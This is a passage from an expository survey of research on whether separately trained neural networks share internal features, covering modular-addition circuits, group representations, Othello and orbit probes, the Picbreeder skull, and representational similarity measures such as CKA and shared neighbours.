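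Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, used a simpler measure, the root mean square distance d between the two networks' lists of scores, after shifting the scores for each input so that they add up to zero. They proved that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (Mμ)

where μ is the variance of the scores in the direction in which they vary least, out of the M directions that they use. In the cat and truck example, the scores for each picture differ by ρ for two of the outputs, so d² is 2ρ². When ρ is 10, d² is 200 and μ is 100, and the guaranteed correlation is 1 − 200/200 = 0. The actual correlation is 0.5, because both networks separate animals from vehicles along one direction and the other direction does not match at all. Unlike the KL divergence, the logit distance shows that something is wrong.

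A small KL divergence limits the logit distance d if both networks give every output a probability of at least τ, but the bound is very loose. The bound on d² is 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. In the example with ρ = 10, the bound is about 350 million, while the true value of d² is 200.

The 2026 paper also tested how this affects readable properties. The researchers trained "teacher" networks on synthetic pictures of birds, using both the species and one attribute of each bird, such as the colour of its crest. They then trained "student" networks to imitate the teachers' species probabilities. A linear probe recovered the attribute from the teachers with an accuracy of 0.92. For students trained to minimise the KL divergence, the probe's accuracy was only 0.06, compared with 0.03 for guessing, even though these students identified the species slightly better than their teachers. For students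 trained to match the scores, it was 0.72 to 0.75.

So a network can reproduce another network's answers almost perfectly without sharing that network's readable features. However, the students trained on scores also ended up with a smaller KL divergence than those trained to minimise it, so part of their advantage may have come from easier training rather than from the measure itself.

### Recovering independent causes

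Everything so far concerns whether two networks match each other. A harder goal is for a network's representation to match the causes that produced the data, such as the size and brightness of a ball in a set of pictures. Researchers call a representation disentangled if changing one cause changes only one of its numbers. They hoped networks could learn such representations from unlabelled pictures.

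Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Let z₁ be the ball's size and z₂ its brightness, and suppose that they are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. Define two other numbers,

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2  and  v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The numbers u and v are also independent and also follow the standard normal distribution. A program that starts from u and v, converts them back to size and brightness, and draws the ball will produce the same pictures equally often. Nobody who has only the pictures can tell whether the program started from size and brightness or from u and v. But if the ball's size increases by 1, both u and v change by about 0.71, so a representation with one unit for u and another for v is entangled.

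The theorem covers any two or more independent causes with a probability density. If the causes are not normal, one can stretch each until it is, rotate them as above, and undo the stretching. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had obtained a similar result in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to separate independent signals after an unknown nonlinear process has mixed them.

Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. They leave open the possibility of disentanglement, since real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. But this requires a method that favours one kind of solution and data that fit that kind.

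One way to make the causes recoverable again is to assume that the mixing is linear and the causes are not normally distributed. For example, two independent causes that are each spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, and the new coordinates are no longer independent, because a point at the far left or right must have a height near zero. We can therefore identify the original axes by requiring the coordinates to be independent.

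Interventions are another remedy. Suppose the pictures come in pairs that differ in only one cause. When size changes, both u and v change, but only one of z₁ and z₂ does, so a method that looks for coordinates that change one at a time can reject u and v. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe a method of this kind for language models. Given pairs of texts that differ in varied ways, it recovers the concepts that change, up to their order and scale. That would be enough to say what each coordinate stands for, whereas recovering the concepts only up to an arbitrary linear map would not. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the texts, the method can't separate them, just as Hinton's two family trees can't separate generation from age.

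### Agreement is not truth about the task

The linear identifiability theorem relates networks only to each other, so it applies to misleading features as well as good ones. Suppose a linear probe can detect snow from the last layer of a network that tells huskies from wolves. If the diversity condition holds, a linear probe can also detect snow from the last layer of any other network that gives the same probabilities. Roeder and colleagues similarly warn that a biased representation may become fixed for a particular data set and seem more objective than it is. Joshi and colleagues say more generally that identifiability is about what evidence can recover, "not about what entities exist".

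The guarantee also covers only the inputs on which the networks agree. The proof works input by input, so the matrix that relates two networks on one set of inputs may not relate them on others. Two networks that agree exactly on both of Hinton's families could differ considerably on a third.

Complete success at a task does not fix a network's features, even when someone can specify the right answer in every case, as for addition. Each question in such a task has one right answer, with a probability of 1. Networks that gave exactly these probabilities would agree everywhere, and their shared features would depend on the task alone. But a network with finite scores can only come close to 1. The two networks that classified cats and trucks did so, and they had incompatible last layers even though they were right about every picture. If separately trained networks do arrive at the same features,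 the explanation must therefore include how they were built and trained.

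## Experiments on tasks whose structure is known

People understand the structure of a few small tasks well enough to compare it directly with what a network has learned. A standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, where the count starts again after a full turn. With the five numbers 0 to 4, the sum of 3 and 4 is 2, because 7 is one full turn of 5 plus 2. A trained network can get every such sum right. The retraining step of the Dreyfus argument then doesn't apply, because it starts from a wrong answer.

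### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, to add modulo 113. They trained the main network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each number had its own input unit, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

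The trained network codes each number as an angle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it places the number a at the angle 2πka/p on a circle, where p is the number of numbers, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It does the same for b. It then combines the two with the school identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y  and  sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

which give the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. Finally, it scores every possible answer c by

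cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, that is, when a + b − c is a multiple of p. Sums of p or more wrap around correctly because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same point. With p = 5, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4, the scores are as follows.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

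With 113 numbers, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the closest wrong answers at any single frequency. When the frequency k is 1, the two neighbouring answers score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The main network therefore adds up the scores for frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Answers with nearly equal scores at one frequency have very different scores at another. For example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. If the five frequencies count equally, though, its total is only about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

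To test whether the network relies on these frequencies, Nanda and colleagues deleted them one at a time from its output scores, a method called ablation. Deleting any of the five greatly increased the network's error, while deleting any other frequency did not increase it. Deleting everything except the five reduced the error by 70 per cent. When they instead removed ten directions from the hidden activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, the error rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

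The network soon memorised the training pairs and answered them all correctly without using the five frequencies. The angles developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training pairs, and the network got the other pairs right only after that. The training procedure shrank the weights at every step, as Hinton's did, and this seems to have favoured the angles because they need smaller weights than memorising does. Without the shrinkage or a similar constraint, the networks never generalised. Further training on the same examples therefore replaced features that reflected only the training data with features that hold for every pair.

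### What a new seed changes

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found in *A Toy Model of Universality* that different seeds lead to different frequencies. We would expect this from the task when the modulus is a prime number such as 113. If a + b = c, then multiplying all three numbers by 14 gives another true sum. Frequency 14 on the original numbers is the same as frequency 1 on the multiplied ones, so the task gives no reason to prefer either. It allows 56 equally good circles, and the random start influences which ones a network uses.

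If two networks each used a random five of the 56 frequencies, they would share none about 61 per cent of the time. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of input pairs, so the parts of the two last hidden layers that determine the answers would then have no linear relationship, even though both networks got every sum right. Nielsen and colleagues had proved only that such pairs of networks can exist. The results on modular addition suggest that ordinary training can produce them.

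*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes a more drastic change, in which the networks' weights can take only two or three values. These networks still tended to learn a similar algorithm based on waves, though the restriction added noise that made it harder to read.

### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai and colleagues then asked whether other tasks have a solution of the same kind. They trained networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group, which is a set of operations that one can carry out in succession and undo. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, but in that group the order of the operations matters.

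Mathematicians often study a group by assigning a matrix to each element, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. They call such an assignment ρ a representation, a different sense of the word from the one used so far. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks combine a and b in three steps.

1. The network turns a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
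2. It multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab), the matrix of the right answer.
3. It multiplies ρ(ab) by the inverse of each candidate's matrix ρ(c) and adds up the diagonal of the result. This sum, the trace, is largest when c is the right answer.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of the plane. The trace of a rotation by θ is 2 cos θ, so the last step gives twice the score in the table above.

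Their main network for rearranging five objects used two representations. One assigns 1 to a rearrangement made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number. This sign narrows the choice only to 60 of the 120 candidates. The other, called the standard representation, assigns each rearrangement a 4 × 4 matrix whose trace is the number of objects that stay in place, minus one. A candidate's score is therefore the number of objects it puts in the right place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and a wrong one scores at most 2, because two arrangements of five objects cannot differ in only one place.

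Of the 128 hidden units, 119 responded to the standard representation, seven responded to the sign representation, and two were always off. The traces of these two representations together explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. When the researchers removed the answer's matrix in the standard representation from the hidden activations, the error rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

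Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups, with four seeds for each of two architectures, and on 50 seeds for the permutations of five objects. All the networks fitted the three steps, but they varied in which representations they used. Most of the 50 used the sign and standard representations, some used others, and none used the one with 6 × 6 matrices. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than simpler networks, although they had more weights. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the results support weak universality, in which networks share principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. They rejected strong universality, in which similar training always leads to the same features.

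Dashiell Stander and colleagues disputed even the shared principle in 2024. They examined networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead of matrix multiplication, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). A coset is a set of elements of a group that are equivalent in some respect. For example, the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to third place form a coset. A network can find the answer by identifying enough cosets that contain it and finding where they overlap.

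The two accounts are closer than they sound. A 5 × 5 table of 0s and 1s can record where a rearrangement moves each object, with one entry showing whether the first object moves to third place. The standard representation is this table with one redundant dimension removed. So a unit that responded only to the coset of rearrangements that move the first object to third place would also look like a unit for the standard representation. The scores fit both accounts too, because the number of objects in the right place equals the number of such cosets that the candidate shares with the right answer. Most of the evidence for matrices is therefore compatible with cosets. The accounts differ on how the hidden units get from a and b to the answer, which Chughtai and colleagues had worked out explicitly only for the sign.

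### Clocks and pizzas

Meanwhile, the account of modular addition had run into trouble of its own. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported two different mechanisms, which they called the clock and the pizza. Both place the inputs on a circle. A clock adds the angles, as in the algorithm above. A pizza adds the points themselves, as one adds arrows:

(cos x + cos y, sin x + sin y)

In the example with p = 5, the number 3 lies at 216 degrees and 4 at 288 degrees. The clock algorithm adds these angles to get 504 degrees, or 144 after a full turn, which is the position of 2. The pizza algorithm produces an arrow of length 1.62 at 252 degrees, halfway between the two inputs. The pair 1 and 1 also sums to 2, but its arrow points in the opposite direction, at 72 degrees, so later layers have to give opposite arrows the same answer. They also receive a weaker signal when the two inputs lie on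 nearly opposite sides of the circle, because the arrow is then very short.

Zhong and colleagues varied the attention component from fixed and uniform to fully trainable. They associated the pizza algorithm with uniform attention and the clock algorithm with trainable attention, and found that one network could contain both. This looked like a clear counterexample to universality, since the task and the data were the same.

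Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that the difference is mostly an illusion. They rely on a finding that the total input to a first-layer hidden unit is close to

cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ)

where n is the modulus, f is the unit's frequency, and the phases φ and ψ determine which values of a and b excite the unit most. They proved that if φ equals ψ in every unit, all the units with a given frequency depend on just two numbers, the coordinates of the pizza's arrow. The inputs then fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the units depend on four numbers, the cosines and sines of both angles, and the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The disc is a flattened copy of the torus, since adding its coordinates in pairs gives the arrow. A clock does not fit either case.

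They checked this on two of Zhong's networks, one supposed to be a clock and the other a pizza. In both, two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation at a given frequency, as expected for a disc. Then they trained four kinds of network to add modulo 59, with 703 of each kind according to their appendix (the main text seems to say 703 in all). For each hidden unit, they recorded the pair of inputs, a and b, that activated it most. In three kinds of network, including both of Zhong's, a and b were nearly equal in these pairs, so the phases matched. In the fourth kind, which received the codes for a and b side by side instead of combined, the phases did not match and the inputs formed a torus.

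They compared two kinds of network by measuring a distance between the distributions of these pairs, which is zero if the distributions are the same. The distance was about 0.02 between Zhong's two kinds, and between 0.10 and 0.12 when either was compared with a simpler network that adds the two codes. All the differences were statistically significant, so the supposed clocks and pizzas are nearly but not exactly alike. The result also applies only to the input to the first hidden layer after attention. The circle of sums that defines a clock does appear in later layers and in the output scores. This is consistent with Nanda and colleagues, who found the angle of a + b in the outputs of the hidden units.

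### The level at which networks agree

McCracken and colleagues propose one abstract algorithm for all these networks, which they relate to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that 8 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and of 3 when divided by 5. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, so 8 is the only one that lies in both cosets. A prime such as 113 has no factors besides 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues use approximate cosets instead. At frequency 2 with seven numbers, the order around the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, and an approximate coset is a run of neighbours in this order, such as 3, 0 and 4. Units with different frequencies pick out different approximate cosets that contain the answer, and adding the units' outputs singles it out.

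They also proved that a few random frequencies are enough. With m frequencies, the right answer scores m. It beats every wrong answer by more than δm, with a probability of at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Six frequencies are enough for n = 113, a lead of a tenth of the score (δ = 0.1) and a probability of 0.9, and eight are enough if the modulus is ten times as large. The number of frequencies in the trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, but networks with one hidden layer and no trainable code for the numbers learned all n/2 frequencies, rounded down. Adding a second hidden layer or a trainable code reduced this to a few, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

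Whether the networks have learned "the same thing" depends on how one describes them.

| Description | Does it stay the same? |
|---|---|
| Which frequencies a network uses | No, they change with the seed |
| How many frequencies it uses | No, from a handful to all of them, depending on the architecture |
| The shape of the activity entering the first layer | In part: a disc in three architectures and a torus in a fourth |
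| First-layer units that each follow a wave of one frequency | Nearly always, especially in wide networks |
| Numbers on circles that close after n steps | Yes, in the networks studied |

We can always find agreement between networks if we describe them vaguely enough. For example, they all "compute the sum", but that doesn't explain how they do it. The idea of an approximate coset is nearly this vague. A single wave is positive along one unbroken stretch of its circle, so any unit that follows a single wave automatically satisfies the definition. The more substantive claim is that the units follow waves, which could have been false, since a memorising network would not show them. McCracken and colleagues also replaced the first-layer units with pure waves in networks of many sizes and depths, and this generally left the accuracy intact. Their extension to other groups is only a conjecture,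 based on Stander's cosets for rearrangements.

The circle is the best example so far of a feature that reflects task structure. We know from arithmetic, without looking at a network, that the numbers modulo n form a cycle. The feature also holds for pairs that the network never saw. But different networks share only the type of code, not a unit or even a particular direction in activation space. Someone who found frequency 14 in one network and looked for it in another would probably not have found it.

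### The board in Othello

Simulated worlds are harder, because the network receives only sequences produced by the world and never the world's state. The board game Othello became a common test. Two players take turns to place tiles on an 8 × 8 board, and the network receives only the list of moves. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that probes could recover the board from the activations of a network trained to predict the next move. Neel Nanda and two colleagues then found that the results of such probes depended on whether the researcher described the board by colour or by whose turn it was, although anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other. A later analysis of an Othello network concluded that it used a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb, instead of a coherent model of the board.

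Probes don't show whether the network would use its representation of the board for anything new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) proposed a test of this, the inductive bias probe, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* An inductive bias is a tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the examples allow both.

1. The researcher specifies the states of the world and which state each sequence leads to.
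2. The researcher makes up a small task by assigning 0 or 1 at random to each state, and labels 100 sequences accordingly.
3. A copy of the trained network learns this task by further training, and then labels other sequences.
4. The researcher repeats this with 100 different made-up tasks.
5. One score measures how often the copies give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same state. Another measures how often they give different labels to sequences that lead to different states. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network.

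The simplest world is a line of positions, called a lattice. A walker starts at position 1 and can step right, step left or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. If a made-up task labels the first sequence 1, a network that relies on positions should also label the second 1.

Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the next move, then tested them on made-up tasks. For comparison, they gave the same tasks to untrained networks with random weights. The table lists the untrained networks' scores first, then the trained networks', for a lattice of five positions and for Othello.

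| Network | Lattice, same position | Lattice, different positions | Othello, same board | Othello, different boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35, 0.57 | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.23, 0.63 | 0.99, 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.92 | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.68, 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27, 0.48 | 0.74, 0.68 | 0.71, 0.70 | 0.84, 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26, 0.57 | 0.77, 0.87 | 0.30, 0.68 | 0.93, 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24, 0.62 | 0.79, 0.86 | 0.47, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.69 |

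Training on moves usually helped on the lattice, but on Othello it made every network worse at telling different boards apart and did not improve the transformer's score for the same state. Yet about 90 per cent of the moves the networks rated most likely in Othello were legal. Vafa and colleagues write that all the networks did worse on Othello than on the lattice. Their figures support this for the score for different states, but four of the five networks did better on Othello on the score for the same state.

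The networks tended to confuse different boards that allow exactly the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often drew the wrong board but one with the right legal moves. This makes sense given the original training. The network receives the whole list of earlier moves at every step, so to predict the next one it needs to work out only which moves are legal now. A feature that groups boards by their legal moves reflects the structure of that task very well, even though it represents the game poorly.

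A low score also does not show that the information is absent, because the further training might miss something that a probe could read. Still, networks with better scores learned more easily to answer new questions about the board, such as which player has more tiles.

### Accurate orbits without the force

Vafa and colleagues also ran a larger experiment on planetary orbits. Kepler described these orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century, and Newton later explained them by a force that also applies to many other problems. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns this force. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, explaining more than 99.99 per cent of the variance.

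They then further trained the network to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using 1 per cent of the true forces as examples. Its predictions for the remaining positions were poor. For a larger test on 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Under Newton's law, the force between masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is proportional to m₁m₂/r². The program recovered this law from the predictions of a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. When given the transformer's predictions, the program produced a different formula for each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which makes no physical sense.

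The planets' positions contain no information about their masses, because a light planet and a heavy one follow the same orbit around a much heavier sun, and the simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another. A network therefore cannot work out the masses, or the forces that depend on them, in a completely new system from positions alone. The force experiments avoid this problem. For our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces along each orbit so that the largest was 1, which removes the mass and leaves only the effect of distance. In the larger test, they included two true forces from each new system in the training examples. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion depends on both masses, and the fitted formula was still wrong.

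So the network had found regularities that are good enough for orbits but do not carry over to forces. Vafa and colleagues suggest that it behaves as if it had a collection of local rules, each valid for some of the data, so the regularities may not even be distorted versions of the law. They also cite work by Pablo Lemos and colleagues, who did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, using a network whose architecture already contained his laws of motion. Some of the structure therefore came from the designers, as it did with NETtalk's output code.

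### One skull, two networks

Orbits and forces are different tasks, so the transformer may simply have learned the task it was given. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give the same output for every possible input. Each network draws a picture by taking a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returning the colour there. The picture is therefore a complete record of the network's behaviour.

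One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. They saw 15 at a time and chose the ones they liked, and a program randomly changed the networks that generated them. Nobody set a target, and after many generations one of the pictures was a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged its network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the usual step-by-step adjustment of the weights. The trained network's skull looks identical to the original.

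Each hidden unit's activity also forms a picture. In the evolved network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show a patchwork, and the two halves of the picture match only in the final output. The researchers also changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, this might open the mouth or close an eye, and the result still looked like a skull, whereas in the trained network it produced meaningless distortions.

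Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts do the same job in different places, and entangled because changing one aspect of the picture disturbs others. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed goal tends to produce such representations, including in large networks. If they are right, a network can produce the correct output in every case and still have no feature for an obvious regularity of its task, such as the symmetry of a skull.

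The evidence for this is narrow because it comes from only the skull and two other Picbreeder images. The architecture, including unusual units that compute sines and bell curves, had evolved together with the picture it drew, though the researchers got the same result with standard units. They chose which weight changes to display but published all of them. They do not claim that every use of gradient descent has this effect. Changing one weight by hand is also only a rough guide to what further training would do, since training adjusts all the weights together.

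The symmetry might be present in combinations of units even if no single unit shows it, so Kumar and colleagues examined combinations too. They also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the evolved one still produced sensible variations. Other critics of conventional training accept the finding. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, treats it as a case of gauge ambiguity, the freedom to change the internal description without changing the predictions. The paper is theoretical and leaves experiments for later.

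This ambiguity also suggests the best reply, which is that the trained network was given the colour of every point and never had to predict an unseen one. A patchwork that fits every point has no more error than a symmetrical solution, so minimising error would not favour the symmetrical one. Visitors produced the evolved network by repeatedly choosing among its altered versions, which favoured networks whose random changes led to something recognisable. The comparison therefore shows that a perfect fit does not require organised features, but it is weaker evidence about training in which the network must generalise.

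In modular addition, the network saw only 30 per cent of the pairs and training penalised large weights, and gradient descent found an organised solution. Its five frequencies all do the same job, but they are not a fracture, because the network uses all five for every sum, whereas the parts of a fractured representation handle different cases. A fairer test of the skull would hide most of its right half during training and penalise large weights. If the network could then draw the hidden part from the left half, it would have found the symmetry.

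## Comparing networks trained separately

For most tasks, unlike modular addition, nobody can write down the structure in advance. Researchers can still train several networks on such a task, with different seeds, architectures or data, and check whether the same features recur. Whether they find agreement depends a good deal on how they compare the networks.

### Units, similarity tables and neighbours

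The most direct method is to give two networks the same inputs and pair up the individual units whose activities rise and fall together. Yixuan Li and colleagues did this for image classifiers in a 2015 paper on what they called convergent learning, and found counterparts for some units but not others. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported that only a small share of the neurons in GPT-2 language models recur in models trained from different random seeds.

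Networks can arrange their inputs alike without having matching units, as with NETtalk, so two other methods compare whole layers. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts with a table of similarities for each network. The researcher subtracts the average activation, then takes the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j to get the entry Kᵢⱼ. If L is the other network's table, then

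CKA = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

The similarity score is 1 if the two tables are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Rotating a network's activation space or scaling all its activations by the same number does not change the score.

The other method counts shared neighbours and ignores the sizes of the similarities. For each input, the researcher lists the k nearest other inputs in each network and calculates the fraction that appears on both lists, then averages the fractions over all inputs.

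The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose each of three networks represents an English grandfather and grandson and an Italian grandfather and grandson as the corners of a rectangle. The rectangle's width is the distance between the nationalities, and its height is the distance between the generations. The last four rows give the English grandfather's entries in each similarity table.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
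|---|---|---|---|
| Width (nationality) | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Height (generation) | 1.1 | 1 | 10 |
| With himself | 0.5525 | 0.5525 | 25.25 |
| With the Italian grandfather | 0.0525 | −0.0525 | 24.75 |
| With the English grandson | −0.0525 | 0.0525 | −24.75 |
| With the Italian grandson | −0.5525 | −0.5525 | −25.25 |

One person's entries are enough to calculate CKA, because everyone else's are the same four numbers in another order. CKA is 0.98 for A and B, and 0.78 for A and C. But each person's nearest neighbour is the relative's counterpart of the same generation in A and C, and the compatriot in B. If we compare only nearest neighbours (k = 1), A therefore shares every neighbour with C and none with B.

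Both measures are correct. A and B are both almost square, so a small difference determines which point is nearest. C is far more elongated than A, but all its distances are in the same order as A's.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks become more alike as they grow larger and more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. They hypothesised that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, meaning the joint distribution of the events in the world that produce the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things, which here correspond to pictures and texts. Most of the evidence concerns whether networks converge rather than what they converge on.

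Some of the evidence comes from model stitching, in which researchers feed the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of another through a small trained connecting layer. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi found that a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, still worked well when they joined it to one trained on photographs of places. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. In 2023 Amil Dravid and colleagues found "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models.

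Huh and colleagues then compared 78 vision models by how many neighbours they shared. Models that transferred well to many other tasks were similar to one another, while weaker models varied more. To compare vision models with language models, they gave the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. If a vision model and a language model represent the world similarly, pictures that are neighbours in the vision model should have captions that are neighbours in the language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it tended to share with the vision models.

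However, the agreement was modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one such pair of models on 1,024 pictures, with k = 10. This means the models shared an average of 1.35 of each picture's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 neighbours expected by chance.

Huh and colleagues suggested three causes of convergence. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer suit many tasks than a few. Larger networks can represent more functions, so they are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one, whereas small networks can only approximate it in different ways. They also suggested that larger networks have a stronger bias towards simple solutions.

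*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) gives some theoretical support to the first cause. It argues that networks can converge on a shared representation if their tasks together span the space that underlies the data. But even a perfect solution need not be unique. Several circles work equally well for modular addition, and making the network larger does not make any of them a better solution than the others. Many tasks can also share a misleading regularity. If every husky in a collection of photographs stands on snow, training a network on many tasks that use those photographs will not teach it to separate huskies from snow.

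Huh and colleagues acknowledge another limit, that different senses carry different information. Touch can convey the shape of an object but not its colour, so a network that learns from touch alone may never match one that learns from pictures.

### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that larger models can seem more alike even when they have nothing in common. If someone shuffles the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, the expected CKA is not zero. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give it as

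√(P₁P₂) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of inputs, and P₁ and P₂ are the effective dimensions of the two layers, roughly the number of directions in which their activations vary substantially. With 1,024 inputs, two layers with an effective dimension of 100 would have a CKA of about 0.10 by chance, and two with 400 would have about 0.39. The chance level for shared neighbours is k/(n − 1), which does not depend on the size of the network.

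Deeper models also have more chances of a high score, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 40 allow 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects. They shuffled the pairings many times and searched all the layers again after each shuffle. They found the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded, and replaced the observed score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with 0 if s was below τ.

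Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Another test suggested that the models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They therefore proposed an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because two networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours. Their results give little evidence that networks converge on distances, but do not rule it out.

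In October 2026, Shi and colleagues traced part of the loss to the search over layers. The layers with the highest chance level set the threshold, and they are not necessarily the layers with the highest real score. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.35. The corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.23, so the correction reverses their order.

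To see how much this matters in practice, Shi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between CKA and model size within four families of language models. The correlation is 1 if every larger model in a family has a higher CKA score than every smaller one.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
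| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the score grew faster than the threshold. When the researchers chose the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. This reopens the question of global convergence but does not settle it. Two families had only three model sizes, too few for a statistically significant trend.

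Like Huh and colleagues, they had capped extreme activations before comparing the models. In another check, they left out this step, and the trends for BLOOMZ at the middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for shared neighbours. So the evidence for local convergence also depends on how researchers prepare the activations.

### Coarse groups and fine distinctions

In a small collection, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. Among a thousand pictures, there may be only one other car for a photograph of a car to match, and it will be the nearest neighbour in both a vision model and a language model. With a million pictures, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it may be a caption that mentions the same make.

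Koepke and colleagues tested this by enlarging the collection from 1,024 pictures to 15 million. With k = 10, the share of neighbours common to vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still thousands of times the chance level, but the remaining matches were mostly near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so agreement on close neighbours was possible there. When k grew in proportion to the collection, the agreement between vision and language models stayed roughly constant.

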